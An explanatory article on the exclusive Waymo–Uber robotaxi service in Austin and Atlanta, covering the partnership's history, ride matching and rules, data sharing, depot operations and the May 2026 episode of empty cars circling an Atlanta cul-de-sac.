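# The exclusive Waymo–Uber robotaxi service in Austin and Atlanta

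## The agreement and who does what

Waymo and Uber offer a service in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, using robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. Waymo, which develops self-driving technology, provides the cars and the system that drives them. Uber provides the booking app and looks after the cars between trips. No other app sells Waymo rides in these two cities. The service opened in Austin on 4 March 2025 and in Atlanta on 24 June 2025. It is still running in December 2026, but Waymo has told Uber that it plans to launch its own app in both cities in January 2028.

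### Waymo, Uber and their history

Ride-hailing means ordering a car through a phone app. The rider enters a destination, sees a price, waits while the company finds a car nearby, and pays through the app. Uber is one of the largest ride-hailing companies. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, Uber operates in more than 70 countries and connects riders with independent drivers. Its software predicts demand, sets prices, and handles matching and dispatch, which both matter a good deal in Austin and Atlanta. Matching is choosing which car or driver to offer to a rider's request. Dispatch is sending a particular car to a pickup or to a waiting place.

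Waymo started in 2009 as a project inside Google and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Waymo Driver is its name for the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. Waymo also sells rides through its own app, Waymo One, so it is Uber's competitor as well as its supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo was giving about 200,000 paid rides a week around the time the Austin service opened. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) put the figure above 500,000 and reported that Waymo was operating in eleven US metropolitan areas without Uber.

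Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets after Anthony Levandowski, a top Google engineer, left in 2016 and later became an Uber executive. Uber settled. In 2020 Uber gave up building its own driverless cars, handed its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora (Tan, 2025, *Is Waymo friend or foe to Uber?*). After that, Uber had to rely on other companies for any robotaxis it offered. By early 2025 it had 15 autonomous-vehicle partnerships under what it called its "platform strategy".

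### The Phoenix pilot

Waymo and Uber first worked together in Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo had been selling driverless rides on its own app since 2020. They announced a multi-year partnership there on 23 May 2023. Waymo promised an unspecified "set number" of cars for passenger rides and local deliveries. The cars would work across Waymo's Phoenix service area (the part of the city where its cars accept trips), which then covered a little over 180 square miles.

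Rides began in October 2023, by which time the service area had grown to more than 225 square miles. A rider who requested UberX, Uber Green, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric might be matched with a Waymo and could then confirm the driverless ride (Waymo, 2023). Anyone who wanted to be sure of a Waymo could use the Waymo One app instead. Uber Eats food deliveries followed in April 2024, at first from selected merchants in the Phoenix-area cities of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa.

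Uber disclosed the size of the Phoenix pilot only after it ended. A spokesperson told Bloomberg News that it had been "an intentionally limited deployment", with just over a dozen dedicated cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026). Waymo counted hundreds of thousands of trips. If thirteen cars made 200,000 trips, the least that "hundreds of thousands" can mean, over about 31 months, each car made about 16 trips a day. This estimate is rough because the fleet may have changed over time and Waymo may have counted deliveries, but it suggests that the number of cars, not a shortage of customers, kept the pilot small.

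The deliveries stopped in May 2025, and the rides stopped in May 2026, according to both Waymo and the Financial Times. Neither company made an announcement. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* that riders noticed the cars had disappeared from the Uber app, and that the companies confirmed the split to the news site TechCrunch on 29 June. Uber said the contract had reached its end date, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo called the programme "a productive pilot" and returned the cars to its own Phoenix fleet. That fleet also makes deliveries for DoorDash, a rival of Uber Eats, and carries public-transit passengers under a deal with Via. Uber said it would bring a different robotaxi company to Phoenix but did not name one.

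Uber also said that its experience in Phoenix sped up its work in Austin and Atlanta. That is plausible for the app, which offers riders a Waymo in much the same way in all three cities. Uber got less practice in Phoenix at maintaining a fleet. Tan describes cleaning and charging as services that Uber would "also" provide in Austin and Atlanta, on top of what it did in Phoenix.

### The agreement of September 2024

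On 13 September 2024, Uber and Waymo announced in a joint press release that they would bring robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta from early 2025, "only on the Uber app". The fleet would consist of electric Jaguar I-PACEs that Waymo fits with the Waymo Driver, and would "grow to hundreds over time". The companies did not say how many cars they would start with, when the fleet would reach hundreds or how long the contract would last. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, described the fleet as new and "dedicated", meaning that the cars would serve only Uber's customers.

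The main difference from Phoenix for riders was that they would use only the Uber app, rather than choosing between Uber and Waymo One. In Austin, Waymo was already driving its employees around the city without a human at the wheel, and it planned to admit a limited number of early riders through Waymo One before moving the whole service to Uber in 2025 (Waymo, 2024). In Atlanta, the public would use Uber from the first day. The companies had promised to launch there in early 2025, but the service opened on 24 June.

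The agreement would make Uber the sole seller of rides in the leading American robotaxi in two large cities, without Uber having to pay to develop the technology. *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* (Lung, 2024) reported that Uber's shares rose 6.5% the day the deal was announced, compared with 1.8% for Alphabet's. The arrangement mattered enough to investors that Uber's shares fell 9% three months later, in December 2024, when Waymo said it would enter Miami without Uber.

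Khosrowshahi also argued that a robotaxi company should want to work with Uber because this could raise utilisation, the share of a car's available time spent on paid trips. A robotaxi is expensive and earns money only with a passenger inside, but demand for rides swings widely over a day and a week. A company that runs only robotaxis can buy enough for Saturday night and leave many idle on Tuesday morning, or buy fewer and turn people away on Saturday. A hybrid network, a ride-hailing service that offers both human drivers and robotaxis, can keep the robotaxis working steadily and use human drivers to meet the extra demand at peak times. Such a network "can handle the peaks and valleys much more effectively", Khosrowshahi told investors in August 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive.

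The logic is sound as far as it goes, but how much the arrangement helps Waymo depends on the city. Uber's extra requests raise utilisation where Waymo has more cars than its own customers can fill, but add little where people already want more Waymo rides than the cars can provide. Before the Austin service opened, Tan pointed to San Francisco as a city where demand already exceeded supply. Waymo had no base of paying customers in Austin or Atlanta in 2024, so the argument was strongest there, though it would probably weaken as people in those cities got to know the cars.

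Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that Waymo had turned to Uber because Uber's platform could connect the service with a broad base of riders. In 2024, CBS News had interpreted the deal as a way for Waymo to enter new markets more quickly and earn money for Alphabet. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.15 billion in the first half of that year. The deal also spared Waymo from setting up and staffing its own depots, where workers charge, clean, inspect and repair the cars.

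In return, Waymo gave up part of each fare and most of its direct contact with the customer. Uber's share of the fare is not public. Before the launch, outside analysts whom Tan consulted estimated it at 10% to 20% of the revenue from each ride. Andrew Macdonald, then Uber's senior vice president of mobility, declined to give financial details but said the terms would evolve over time.

### The division of duties

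Uber and Waymo outlined their main responsibilities in their joint press release. Uber would "manage and dispatch" the fleet and provide cleaning, repair and "other general depot operations". Waymo would test and operate the Waymo Driver and handle roadside assistance and "certain rider support functions".

Other sources give more detail on who does what. Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now* is a help page for riders, and Waymo has a similar page. Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) answers questions from human drivers. On the depots, Vimal (2026) reports in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* that Uber oversees the fleet with Avomo, a fleet operator that Uber partly owns and that looks after the Waymo cars in both cities.

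| Duty | Who does it | Details, and what remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Waymo | The Waymo Driver drives the car on every trip. |
| Testing | Waymo | Uber also requires every robotaxi on its app to meet Uber's safety guidelines. Unclear: how Uber checks this. |
| Roadside help | Waymo | Uber and Waymo assigned this to Waymo in 2024. |
| Rider support | Both | Riders can ask for help in the Uber app or on the car's screen. Uber's staff deal with lost property; Waymo's staff can call into the car. Unclear: who handles most other problems. |
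| Matching | Uber, with some say for Waymo | The offer of a Waymo appears in the Uber app. Waymo writes that requests close to a free car get priority. Unclear: which company sets such rules. |
| Dispatch | Uber | Unclear: how far Uber also controls the routes and waiting places of empty cars. |
| Cleaning | Uber, through Avomo | Uber and Waymo assigned this to Uber in 2024. |
| Repair | Uber, through Avomo | Unclear from the 2024 announcement: who repairs the Waymo Driver's sensors and computers. |
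| Charging | Uber, through Avomo | The companies did not name charging in the 2024 release; Tan reported it as Uber's job. |
| Pricing | Uber | The rider pays Uber's rate for the kind of ride requested, the same as with a human driver. |
| Payment | Uber | The rider sees the price beforehand and pays it to Uber. Unclear: how the companies divide the money. |

The companies' roles are hardest to separate in dispatch, which includes repositioning, or moving empty cars between trips to where the company expects the next request. If Uber picks the destination and the Waymo Driver finds the way there, the car's movements depend on both companies. When dozens of empty Waymos circled in an Atlanta cul-de-sac in May 2026, Waymo blamed Uber's routing, and the Financial Times's unnamed sources also held Uber responsible. Uber therefore evidently does more than assign cars to passengers, but neither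 company has explained exactly where its instructions stop and the Waymo Driver's own choices begin.

Uber may not control matching alone, although the word "dispatch" in the press release suggests that it does. A rider in Austin or Atlanta can set a preference for driverless cars in the Uber app, which raises the chance of getting one, but cannot specifically request a Waymo. Uber told Bloomberg that Waymo had chosen to leave out a filter for requesting only driverless cars, according to Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026). This is Uber's account, given after relations had soured. If it is right, Waymo helped design the part of the service that Mawakana later criticised.

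Uber and Waymo divide rider support between them, in a way that riders might find hard to follow. Riders can get help at any hour through the Uber app or the screen in the car. Those who leave something behind must contact Uber, although Waymo uses the car's cameras to find lost items. If a rider is slow to get settled, Waymo's Rider Support team may speak to them over the car's speakers, even if they haven't asked for help.

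### Exclusivity in both directions

Waymo and Uber said publicly that Waymo would sell its rides in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber. They did not advertise that the agreement also bars Uber from offering other companies' robotaxis on its app in those cities.

In July 2026, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice of plans to launch its own app. An Uber spokesperson said the launch would end Waymo's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta and let Uber "launch with other AV [autonomous vehicle] providers" there, according to *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. By this account, each company's promise depends on the other's, so Uber is free to bring in Waymo's rivals once Waymo sells its own rides.

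The evidence that Uber can offer only Waymo's robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta is Uber's own statement and its pattern of partnerships. By April 2026, Uber was offering robotaxis from Avride in Dallas, Motional in Las Vegas, and the Chinese company WeRide in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, according to S&P Global (2026). In Austin and Atlanta it offered only Waymo's. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because most of Uber's other partners had few cars ready for any city. But Uber had no obvious reason to invent a restriction on itself, and its statement is specific enough to accept.

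The arrangement binds only these two companies in these two cities. It didn't prevent Tesla from opening a limited robotaxi service in Austin a few days before the Atlanta launch (Liedtka, 2025, *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta*). Waymo uses its own app in other cities, including Miami and Nashville, and in Nashville it also works with Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Despite the exclusivity, Waymo's cars compete with human drivers inside the Uber app for the same kinds of request. A rider who declines a Waymo or doesn't confirm it in time gets a human driver at the same price.

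Under the present contract, Waymo may offer its own service in the two cities from January 2028, but the contract does not expire until May 2028, according to Vimal's summary of the Financial Times report. Uber says that the current fleet will stay on its app through at least that May and that Waymo's planned app will run alongside the existing service. For a few months, riders in Austin and Atlanta should therefore be able to book a Waymo directly or request an Uber and possibly get a Waymo, as riders in Phoenix could. The arrangement after May 2028 is unsettled, and Waymo has not ruled out a complete separation. Its reasons for giving notice involve complaints from both companies about service, safety and money.

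All of this comes from announcements, spokespeople and journalists' unnamed sources. Neither company published the contract in its announcements, and the press reports don't quote it. US-listed companies must file certain contracts that are material to their business, so the text could in principle appear in Uber's filings. Without it, outsiders cannot check whether Waymo had to supply a minimum number of cars, what standard of cleanliness Uber had to meet, or how soon each company had to tell the other about an incident. These terms would help in judging the companies' later disputes.

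### Timeline to December 2026

In early November 2026, Bloomberg published an interview in which Mawakana explained why Waymo wanted its own app in the two cities. Some outlets presented this as a break with Uber. Ubergizmo's headline described Waymo as ending the partnership, but its article reported that Uber would keep hosting Waymo's cars for as long as both companies agreed. In July, Uber had already confirmed that direct bookings would start in January 2028. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* correctly reported on 6 November that Uber was still the only app for booking a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta.

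| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Waymo and Uber announce their partnership in Phoenix. |
| October 2023 | Uber begins offering Waymo rides in Phoenix; Waymo's own app stays open there. |
| April 2024 | Waymo cars begin delivering Uber Eats orders in Phoenix. |
| 13 September 2024 | The companies announce the exclusive agreement for Austin and Atlanta. |
| 4 March 2025 | The service opens in Austin, with a service area of 37 square miles. |
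| May 2025 | The Phoenix deliveries end. |
| 24 June 2025 | The service opens in Atlanta. |
| May 2026 | The Phoenix rides end; the press reports it in late June. |
| 24 July 2026 | Uber confirms that Waymo has given notice of its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. |
| Early November 2026 | Mawakana explains the plan in an interview, and some headlines announce the end of the partnership. |
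| December 2026 | The service is still running in both cities, under a contract that lasts until at least May 2028. |

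## A ride from request to drop-off

Because riders in Austin and Atlanta can't request a Waymo directly, every trip begins as an ordinary Uber request.

### The request and the match

The rider opens the Uber app, enters a destination and picks a type of ride. Four types can bring a Waymo: UberX (the basic service), Uber Comfort, Uber Electric (formerly Uber Green) and Uber Comfort Electric. Uber left Uber Green off this list when the Atlanta service opened. A rider who picks UberXL, UberX Share or Uber Premier always gets a human driver. The pickup and drop-off must both be inside the service area.

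If an available Waymo is close enough, the app offers it in a pop-up, and Uber dispatches the car only after the rider taps "Accept ride". Asking first takes a few seconds but avoids sending the car to someone who doesn't want it. If the rider doesn't answer, Uber sends a human driver instead, so riders can miss a Waymo by putting their phones away too soon. *TIPS & TRICKS FOR MATCHING WITH A WAYMO ON UBER*, an undated sheet for conference visitors, therefore advises riders to keep the app open after making a request. It also advises them to avoid trips with several stops and rides booked ahead through Uber Reserve.

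The fare is the same for a Waymo as for a car with a human driver, as Axios (2025) reported a month before the Austin launch. A Waymo ride can still cost less, because Waymo tells riders they don't need to tip. A rider who would have tipped a human driver $4 on a $20 fare saves that $4.

Equal fares make it harder to share out a small number of cars. On its own app, Waymo can charge more when demand is high (Waymo, 2023). Uber's fares also rise and fall, but for the whole category of ride. Riders can't pay extra to get a Waymo or get a discount for leaving it to someone else, so who gets one depends largely on location and luck.

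### Distance and the preference setting

The priority for requests near a free car shortens both the rider's wait and the car's unpaid drive to the pickup.

The length of that drive depends heavily on how many cars are free. Atlanta's service area covered 65 square miles at launch, and Atlanta magazine's *Atlanta’s driverless future is already here* put the fleet there at about 100 cars. If 50 of them are free and scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is about 0.6 miles. (For *n* cars spread over *A* square miles, it is roughly half the square root of *A*/*n*.) If only five are free, the average rises to about 1.8 miles, and a human driver is probably closer. Real cars aren't scattered at random, but the estimate shows why a Waymo can be easy to get on a quiet morning and nearly impossible to get on a Saturday night. An Uber spokesperson similarly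 advised avoiding nights and weekends, as well as trips that would use a freeway.

Riders can turn on a preference for driverless cars in the Uber app under Account, Settings, Ride Preferences. The option began on 5 February 2025 as an "interest list", which people in Austin could join before the service opened. Uber gives no figure for how much it improves a rider's chances of getting a Waymo. The setting can affect who gets an available Waymo but doesn't increase the number of cars, so it would give nobody an advantage if everyone in Atlanta turned it on.

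Uber is inconsistent about whether riders must turn on the switch to get a Waymo. At the Austin launch, Uber wrote that anyone requesting an eligible ride could get one, and that the preference would "boost their chances". In its answers to drivers in July 2026, it wrote that riders would "need to opt in and accept the match". Uber's page for Austin riders contains both versions. It first describes matches for people who have already opted in, then recommends opting in to improve the odds. Turning the switch on helps under either version, but it is less clear whether someone who has never touched it will be offered a Waymo.

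Uber does not appear to have added a way to request a Waymo directly, and in August 2026 it was still telling Austin riders that they couldn't. In its answers for drivers, Uber said "Yes" when asked whether riders could choose between drivers and Waymos, but it then described the pop-up, which lets a rider turn down a Waymo for a human driver but not the reverse. This seems not to have changed by November, when Waymo's co-chief executive called the experience a "crapshoot" because riders had no guarantee of a Waymo, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

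### Cancelling human drivers to get a Waymo

Because the app has no button for requesting a Waymo, some riders cancel whenever Uber assigns them a human driver and request the ride again until they get a Waymo.

Business Insider reported that some Uber riders in Atlanta cancel human-driven rides until they get a Waymo, and Jalopnik's *Atlanta Riders Are So Desperate To Try Waymo* retold the story. Nate Galesic, an assistant director in film and television, told Business Insider that he cancelled an average of 20 human-driven rides for every Waymo he got. He had taken 35 Waymo trips, which would mean about 700 cancellations if that average held. He liked being able to sleep on the way home from a long day on set, and he said the difficulty of getting a Waymo had "turned it into a game". Another rider, Andrew Nerney, also cancelled rides to get a Waymo and had taken about five trips. He lived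 just outside the service area, so he had to walk two blocks to meet the car.

Galesic's figure of twenty failures for each success works out to roughly one match in 21 requests, or about 5%. That isn't the chance for an ordinary rider making a single request. Someone who asks again a minute later will usually face the same shortage of free cars, so a run of quick requests produces more failures than the same number spread over a week. The figure is also one enthusiast's estimate, from a time when Uber had only "dozens" of Waymos in Atlanta.

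There is no good evidence of how common it is for riders to cancel human drivers to get a Waymo. Jalopnik wrote of "a lot of Atlantans" but named only the two riders. In February 2026 Axios reported that a "significant number" of Uber users were doing it, but gave no figure and cited the same Business Insider report, so all of this evidence comes from one set of interviews. The interviews show that some people do it and that at least one does it persistently. Uber could measure how common it is by counting riders who cancel a human driver and accept a Waymo soon afterwards.

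The practice makes sense for riders, since a new request gives them another chance at a match. But it can inconvenience the human driver, who may already have set off for the pickup.

### From the kerb to the destination

When the Waymo arrives, a dome on its roof displays the rider's initials, which helps when several identical Jaguars are waiting nearby. Uber also tells riders to check the licence plate. The rider then taps "Unlock car" in the Uber app, which also has buttons for the trunk and the horn.

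The car waits seven minutes for the rider to board, or longer if the rider has reached the car but needs more time to get settled. Up to four people can ride, in any seat except the driver's.

The rider starts the trip from the Uber app, and the car moves off once everyone has buckled up. At the Atlanta launch event, WSB-TV recorded the car's spoken greeting, which gave the destination, a seatbelt reminder and instructions on how to call a support agent. Passengers can choose the music and temperature on a screen. Waymo's terms of service also mention a button that makes the car pull over if someone needs to get out early.

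The trip is usually uneventful. Axios' *Self-driving Waymos for Uber users arrive in Atlanta* (2025) describes its reporter's demonstration ride as "calm and peaceful", apart from an unexpected swerve down a side street to avoid traffic cones and a wood chipper. At the destination, the passengers get out and Uber asks the rider to rate the trip.

Riders in Austin were giving their Waymo trips an average of 4.9 stars out of five, according to *Atlanta*, Uber's announcement of its Atlanta launch (Maredia, 2025). This is the company's own figure from the first few months, and it covers only people who had agreed to ride in a driverless car, since those who disliked the idea had taken a human driver instead. The announcement gives no average for human drivers in Austin for comparison.

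### The rules and their dates

Uber and Waymo publish most of the rules on help pages, which they can change without notice, so the table gives a date for each rule.

| Subject | Rule | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible rides | UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort, Uber Comfort Electric | Uber, July 2026 |
| Excluded rides | UberXL, UberX Share, Uber Premier | Uber, July 2026 |
| Price | The same as with a human driver | Axios, February 2025; Uber, July 2026 |
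| Tips | Not required | Waymo, early 2025 |
| Hours | All day, every day | Uber, September 2026 |
| Waiting time | Seven minutes to board | Uber, May 2025; Uber, September 2026 |
| Airports | No Waymo trips to or from Austin's airport | Uber, May 2025; Uber, September 2026 |
| Airports | No Waymo trips to or from Atlanta's airport | Uber, September 2026 |
| Teen accounts | Not eligible | Uber, September 2026 |
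| Young children | Under-eights sit in the back, in a car seat or booster that the rider brings | Uber, September 2026 |
| Animals | Service animals only | Uber, July 2026 |

The September 2026 dates show when the page was online, but Uber may have written some of it much earlier. The page still used the old name Uber Green, which Uber had replaced on other pages by July. Its rules on waiting and on Austin's airport hadn't changed since May 2025, either because the rules were stable or because Uber was slow to update the page. Either way, a rider who needs to catch a flight should expect a human driver.

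The airport rule matters because airport trips are among the most common reasons to order a car. Together with the limits of the service area, it prevents Waymo cars from serving many Uber trips in both cities, no matter how many cars the companies add.

### Who deals with the customer

Uber handles nearly everything that happens on the rider's phone, while Waymo handles most of what happens in the car.

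| Part of the relationship | Company | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Uber | The rider needs no Waymo account. |
| Price and payment | Uber | The rider sees the price in the Uber app and pays there. |
| Unlocking the car and starting the trip | Uber's app, Waymo's car | The rider taps a button in the app, and the car responds. |
| Music, temperature and greeting | Waymo | The rider uses the car's screen. |
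| Help during the trip | Both | The rider can use the Uber app or the car's screen at any hour. |
| Rating | Uber | The Uber app asks for it after the trip. |
| Lost property | Uber, with Waymo's cameras | The rider reports the loss to Uber's support staff. |
| Cameras and microphones | Waymo | Waymo's staff can see into the car and, during a support call, hear the passengers. |

The biggest difference for Waymo is the account. Its own customers must register with a Google account, but its terms exempt people who request rides through other companies' apps, which it calls "Access Platforms". An Uber customer can therefore ride in Waymos without registering with Waymo. The version of the terms with this exemption dates from October 2023, the month Uber began offering Waymos in Phoenix.

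The rider may still have a contract with both companies. Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* include separate guidelines for riders in autonomous vehicles. The terms also require riders to settle most disputes with Uber, including those over injuries, through individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Riders can still take claims of sexual assault or harassment to court, and small claims to a small claims court. Waymo's 2023 terms also have an arbitration clause, and Waymo wrote them to cover anyone who uses its cars, including guests. It is unclear whether Waymo's terms bind an Uber rider who has never seen them.

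Recovering lost property takes more organising than in an ordinary Uber, where the rider can ask the driver to look for it. The rider finds the trip in the Uber app and contacts Uber's support team. According to a story from The Verge that TechYes republished in June 2026, a support agent in the US takes down the details, and if the item is found, Uber sends a courier to return it for a flat $15. The rider can also collect it from the depot. Uber uses this procedure for several companies' robotaxis.

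Uber has been taking on more of this kind of work. Uber (2026) announced in March that its field teams were already handling lost items, cleaning, towing and replacement rides for robotaxis in "multiple markets". Towing sounds much like the roadside assistance that the 2024 agreement assigned to Waymo, but the announcement isn't evidence that Waymo and Uber have changed who does what in Austin or Atlanta, because Uber didn't name the markets and works with many other robotaxi companies.

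### Cameras, microphones and trip data

Waymo records video inside the car during trips. Both companies tell riders that the cameras help staff check that the car is clean, find lost items, respond to emergencies and see whether passengers are following the rules.

Uber tells riders that the microphones inside the car are "never active" unless someone calls Waymo's Rider Support team during the ride. Waymo (2026) says in its August 2026 privacy policy that it records sound during voice calls with Rider Support and also when a passenger turns the microphones on. Waymo's staff can start a support call themselves, so they may hear a passenger who hasn't asked for help. Microphones outside the car detect sirens, and Waymo has taken steps to limit how much human speech they pick up.

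The same policy is the best public source on what Uber may send to Waymo. It says an Access Platform may share an identifier for the rider, an email address, the requested times and addresses, the trip's location data and route, and any ratings, feedback or customer support questions. These are examples for such platforms in general and don't name Uber, so they show what Waymo is prepared to receive but don't confirm what Uber sends. Uber must send something that identifies the rider, since the car displays the rider's initials. For other data, Waymo's terms refer riders to the privacy policy of the platform they used.

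Waymo collects more from people who use its own app, including their names, phone numbers, payment details and Google profiles, and records of what they tap in the app and how long they wait for a car. None of these is among its examples of what a platform might share. Those examples do include email addresses, and Waymo's policy allows it to use personal information for marketing. If Uber does share addresses, Waymo could in principle email its Uber riders and invite them to use its own app. The contract may well forbid this, since Uber had good reason to insist on such a term.

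Uber also needs data from Waymo, including when the trip begins and ends and where the car is, so that the app can show it approaching. Waymo's policy lists its reasons for disclosing personal information, but has no entry for ride-hailing platforms. The closest entry allows Waymo to share a rider's identity, the time and charge of the trip, the rating and the start and end points with another "entity" that requests or pays for the ride. Uber could fit that description, but most of Waymo's examples concern business accounts, vouchers and subsidised rides. The policy also leaves unclear whether Uber can see the video from inside the car.

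Uber also has records of people who never got into a Waymo, whether they declined one, were too far from a free car, or repeatedly cancelled human drivers in the hope of being matched with one. Waymo would want these records to decide where to add cars, but it can get them only if Uber shares them. With its own app, Waymo would collect them itself, which is one practical reason for a robotaxi company to want direct contact with its riders.

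## Depots, charging and the empty cars in Atlanta's cul-de-sacs

After a drop-off, a human Uber driver decides whether to wait, drive somewhere busier, charge the car, clean the back seat or go home. A robotaxi has no driver to make these decisions or do the cleaning. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber took on most of this work, and it uses Avomo, the fleet operator it partly owns, for the physical work.

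### What happens to a car between trips

Ideally someone nearby requests a ride as soon as the last passenger gets out, and the car goes straight to the next pickup. Otherwise it can wait where it is, drive to a busier area or return to the depot.

Repositioning an empty car makes money only if it raises the chance of a paid trip enough to cover the cost of the drive. Suppose that driving two miles across town costs $1 in electricity and wear, and that a paid trip brings in $8 after its own costs. The move is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting a trip by more than 12.5 percentage points. Uber can estimate that chance from the human-driven trips it sells on the same streets, which is a good reason to put it in charge of repositioning. But this calculation leaves out the extra traffic for people who live along the way, who get no share of the fare.

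At the depot, Avomo's workers clean, maintain and charge the cars, as Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* reported when the Austin service opened. Their daily routine is probably similar to the one described in Hertz's *Autonomous Vehicle Depot Operator*, a job advertisement for another of Uber's robotaxi fleets. The car-rental company sought someone in Mountain View, California, to charge, clean and inspect the cars and get them into position to go out again, as part of a team working around the clock.

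Every depot visit takes a car off the road, so the best time for one is when few people want rides. It is unclear which company tells a car to come in. Waymo has the battery readings, and its staff can check the seats through cameras inside the car. Uber has the demand forecast and, under the 2024 agreement, handles dispatch. A sensible decision needs information from both companies, because a half-charged car might as well go in at three on a Tuesday afternoon but should probably stay out at ten on a Saturday night.

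### Avomo and Uber's stake in it

Avomo is a Spanish company that started work in the United States in early 2025, according to AV Fleet Tech, a trade newsletter about driverless car maintenance. It was hiring experienced car technicians. The newsletter's writer called it an operations company to distinguish it from the developers of self-driving technology.

Axios described Avomo as "formerly Moove Cars", while AV Fleet Tech described it as part of the Moove Cars group. Both descriptions could be right if the American business was renamed and its Spanish parent kept the Moove Cars name.

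Another company, Moove, looks after Waymo cars in other cities and appears to be separate from Avomo. The Road to Autonomy, a newsletter about the robotaxi business, asked whether the car-rental company Avis might come to rival "Moove and Avomo", which implies that they are two companies, though a passing remark is thin evidence. Still, a Spanish firm called Moove Cars would have had an obvious reason to change its name before entering a market that already had a Moove.

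Uber reportedly owns 30% of the business and has pledged up to $185 million to it. It is unclear how much of that money was for the depots in Austin and Atlanta rather than the group's other work. A 30% stake usually brings influence without control, and it gives Uber little extra reason to spend on upkeep. If Uber pays Avomo an extra $100 for cleaning and Avomo keeps $10 of it as profit, Uber's share is $3.

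Waymo had reason to leave the depots to others. Axios wrote that Waymo's core expertise was in developing the technology, not in running ride-hailing networks or fleets.

Waymo also uses outside companies for this work in other cities. Avis looks after its cars in Dallas. In Nashville, Flexdrive, a subsidiary of the ride-hailing company Lyft, handles maintenance, charging and depot work. AV Fleet Tech reported that everyone hired for the Nashville operation, from technicians to depot managers, went through Lyft or Flexdrive.

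In Dallas, Avis made its agreement directly with Waymo, so if a car goes out dirty, Waymo can complain to Avis, which should have cleaned it. In Austin and Atlanta, such a complaint presumably goes to Uber first, because Uber promised Waymo clean cars.

Uber has since found other fleet operators. Hertz set up an affiliate called Oro Mobility and signed two partnerships with Uber, covering both robotaxis and cars with human drivers. AV Fleet Tech interpreted this as the end of Avomo's "monopoly" on running robotaxi fleets for Uber. The deals don't mean that Avomo lost Austin or Atlanta, but they give Uber an alternative if it becomes unhappy with Avomo's work there.

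### Depot sites and charging

Uber, Waymo and Avomo don't appear to have published the addresses, staff numbers or charger numbers of their depots in either city. Nashville is the best comparison because Lyft has disclosed more there. Flexdrive began building an 80,000-square-foot depot near the airport, planned to hire more than 70 full-time staff in a year and expected to open in the autumn of 2026, according to AV Fleet Tech. Waymo's service area in Nashville covered 60 square miles at launch, close to the 65 in Atlanta. A reasonable guess is therefore that Atlanta has dozens of depot workers, although Lyft may be building for a much larger fleet.

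Suppose a fleet of 100 Jaguar I-PACEs uses 60 kilowatt-hours per car per day, about two-thirds of a full battery, or 6,000 kilowatt-hours in total. A 50-kilowatt charger running around the clock could deliver 1,200 kilowatt-hours a day, so five would be enough in principle. But many cars would then be charging when people wanted rides. Charging only at night would keep more cars available by day but require a larger electrical connection. If Avomo did all the charging between midnight and 6 a.m., it would need 20 chargers and a one-megawatt supply, before allowing for losses and the time needed to swap cars.

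A company can ship a hundred more cars to a city much faster than it can get a megawatt of power to a car park. In remarks that The Road to Autonomy reproduced, Brian Choi, the chief executive of Avis, complained of "long lead times from municipal authorities" and mentioned both airports and utilities. He also expected Avis to invest its own capital in future partnerships like the one with Waymo. Slow power connections could have held back the fleets in Austin and Atlanta, but neither Uber nor Waymo has publicly blamed a shortage of chargers.

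Uber has committed $100 million, its largest announced investment in charging, to hubs in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Dallas rather than Austin or Atlanta. AV Fleet Tech linked these hubs to Uber's Waymo partnership, but that must be a mistake, since Uber doesn't sell Waymo rides in any of the three cities.

### Battleview Drive, May 2026

Most of the work on empty cars happens out of sight, but in May 2026 some of it became very visible on Battleview Drive, a residential dead-end street in the Buckhead area of northwest Atlanta.

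Residents told WSB-TV that they had begun seeing driverless Waymos there about two months earlier, which would be around mid-March. For the previous couple of weeks, the cars had been coming in groups, usually early in the morning. They drove to the end of the street, turned round in the cul-de-sac and left, with no passengers inside or waiting. One neighbour said it was happening in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area".

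National outlets, including ABC News, picked up the story on 15 May. ABC's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) credited WSB-TV with the first report. The most widely repeated figure came from one neighbour, who told WSB-TV that roughly 50 cars had driven through between six and seven o'clock the morning before, an average of about one every 72 seconds.

The figure of 50 probably counts passes rather than different cars. If Waymo still had about 100 cars in Atlanta, 50 different ones would have been half the fleet, on one small street just before the morning rush. A dozen cars passing four times each would have looked much the same to residents. Residents' videos showed more than a dozen cars, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. Waymo didn't give a number.

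One resident tried to keep the cars out by placing a sign in the road warning drivers about children. The sign stopped them from entering the cul-de-sac, but they could no longer turn round there. A neighbour said that eight Waymos were stuck at one point.

Some later accounts merged the two events. Vimal, summarising the Financial Times in July, wrote that dozens of Waymos had "blocked" a cul-de-sac. Residents said that dozens of cars had been driving in and out, but that the blockage involved about eight and began after somebody put an obstacle in their way.

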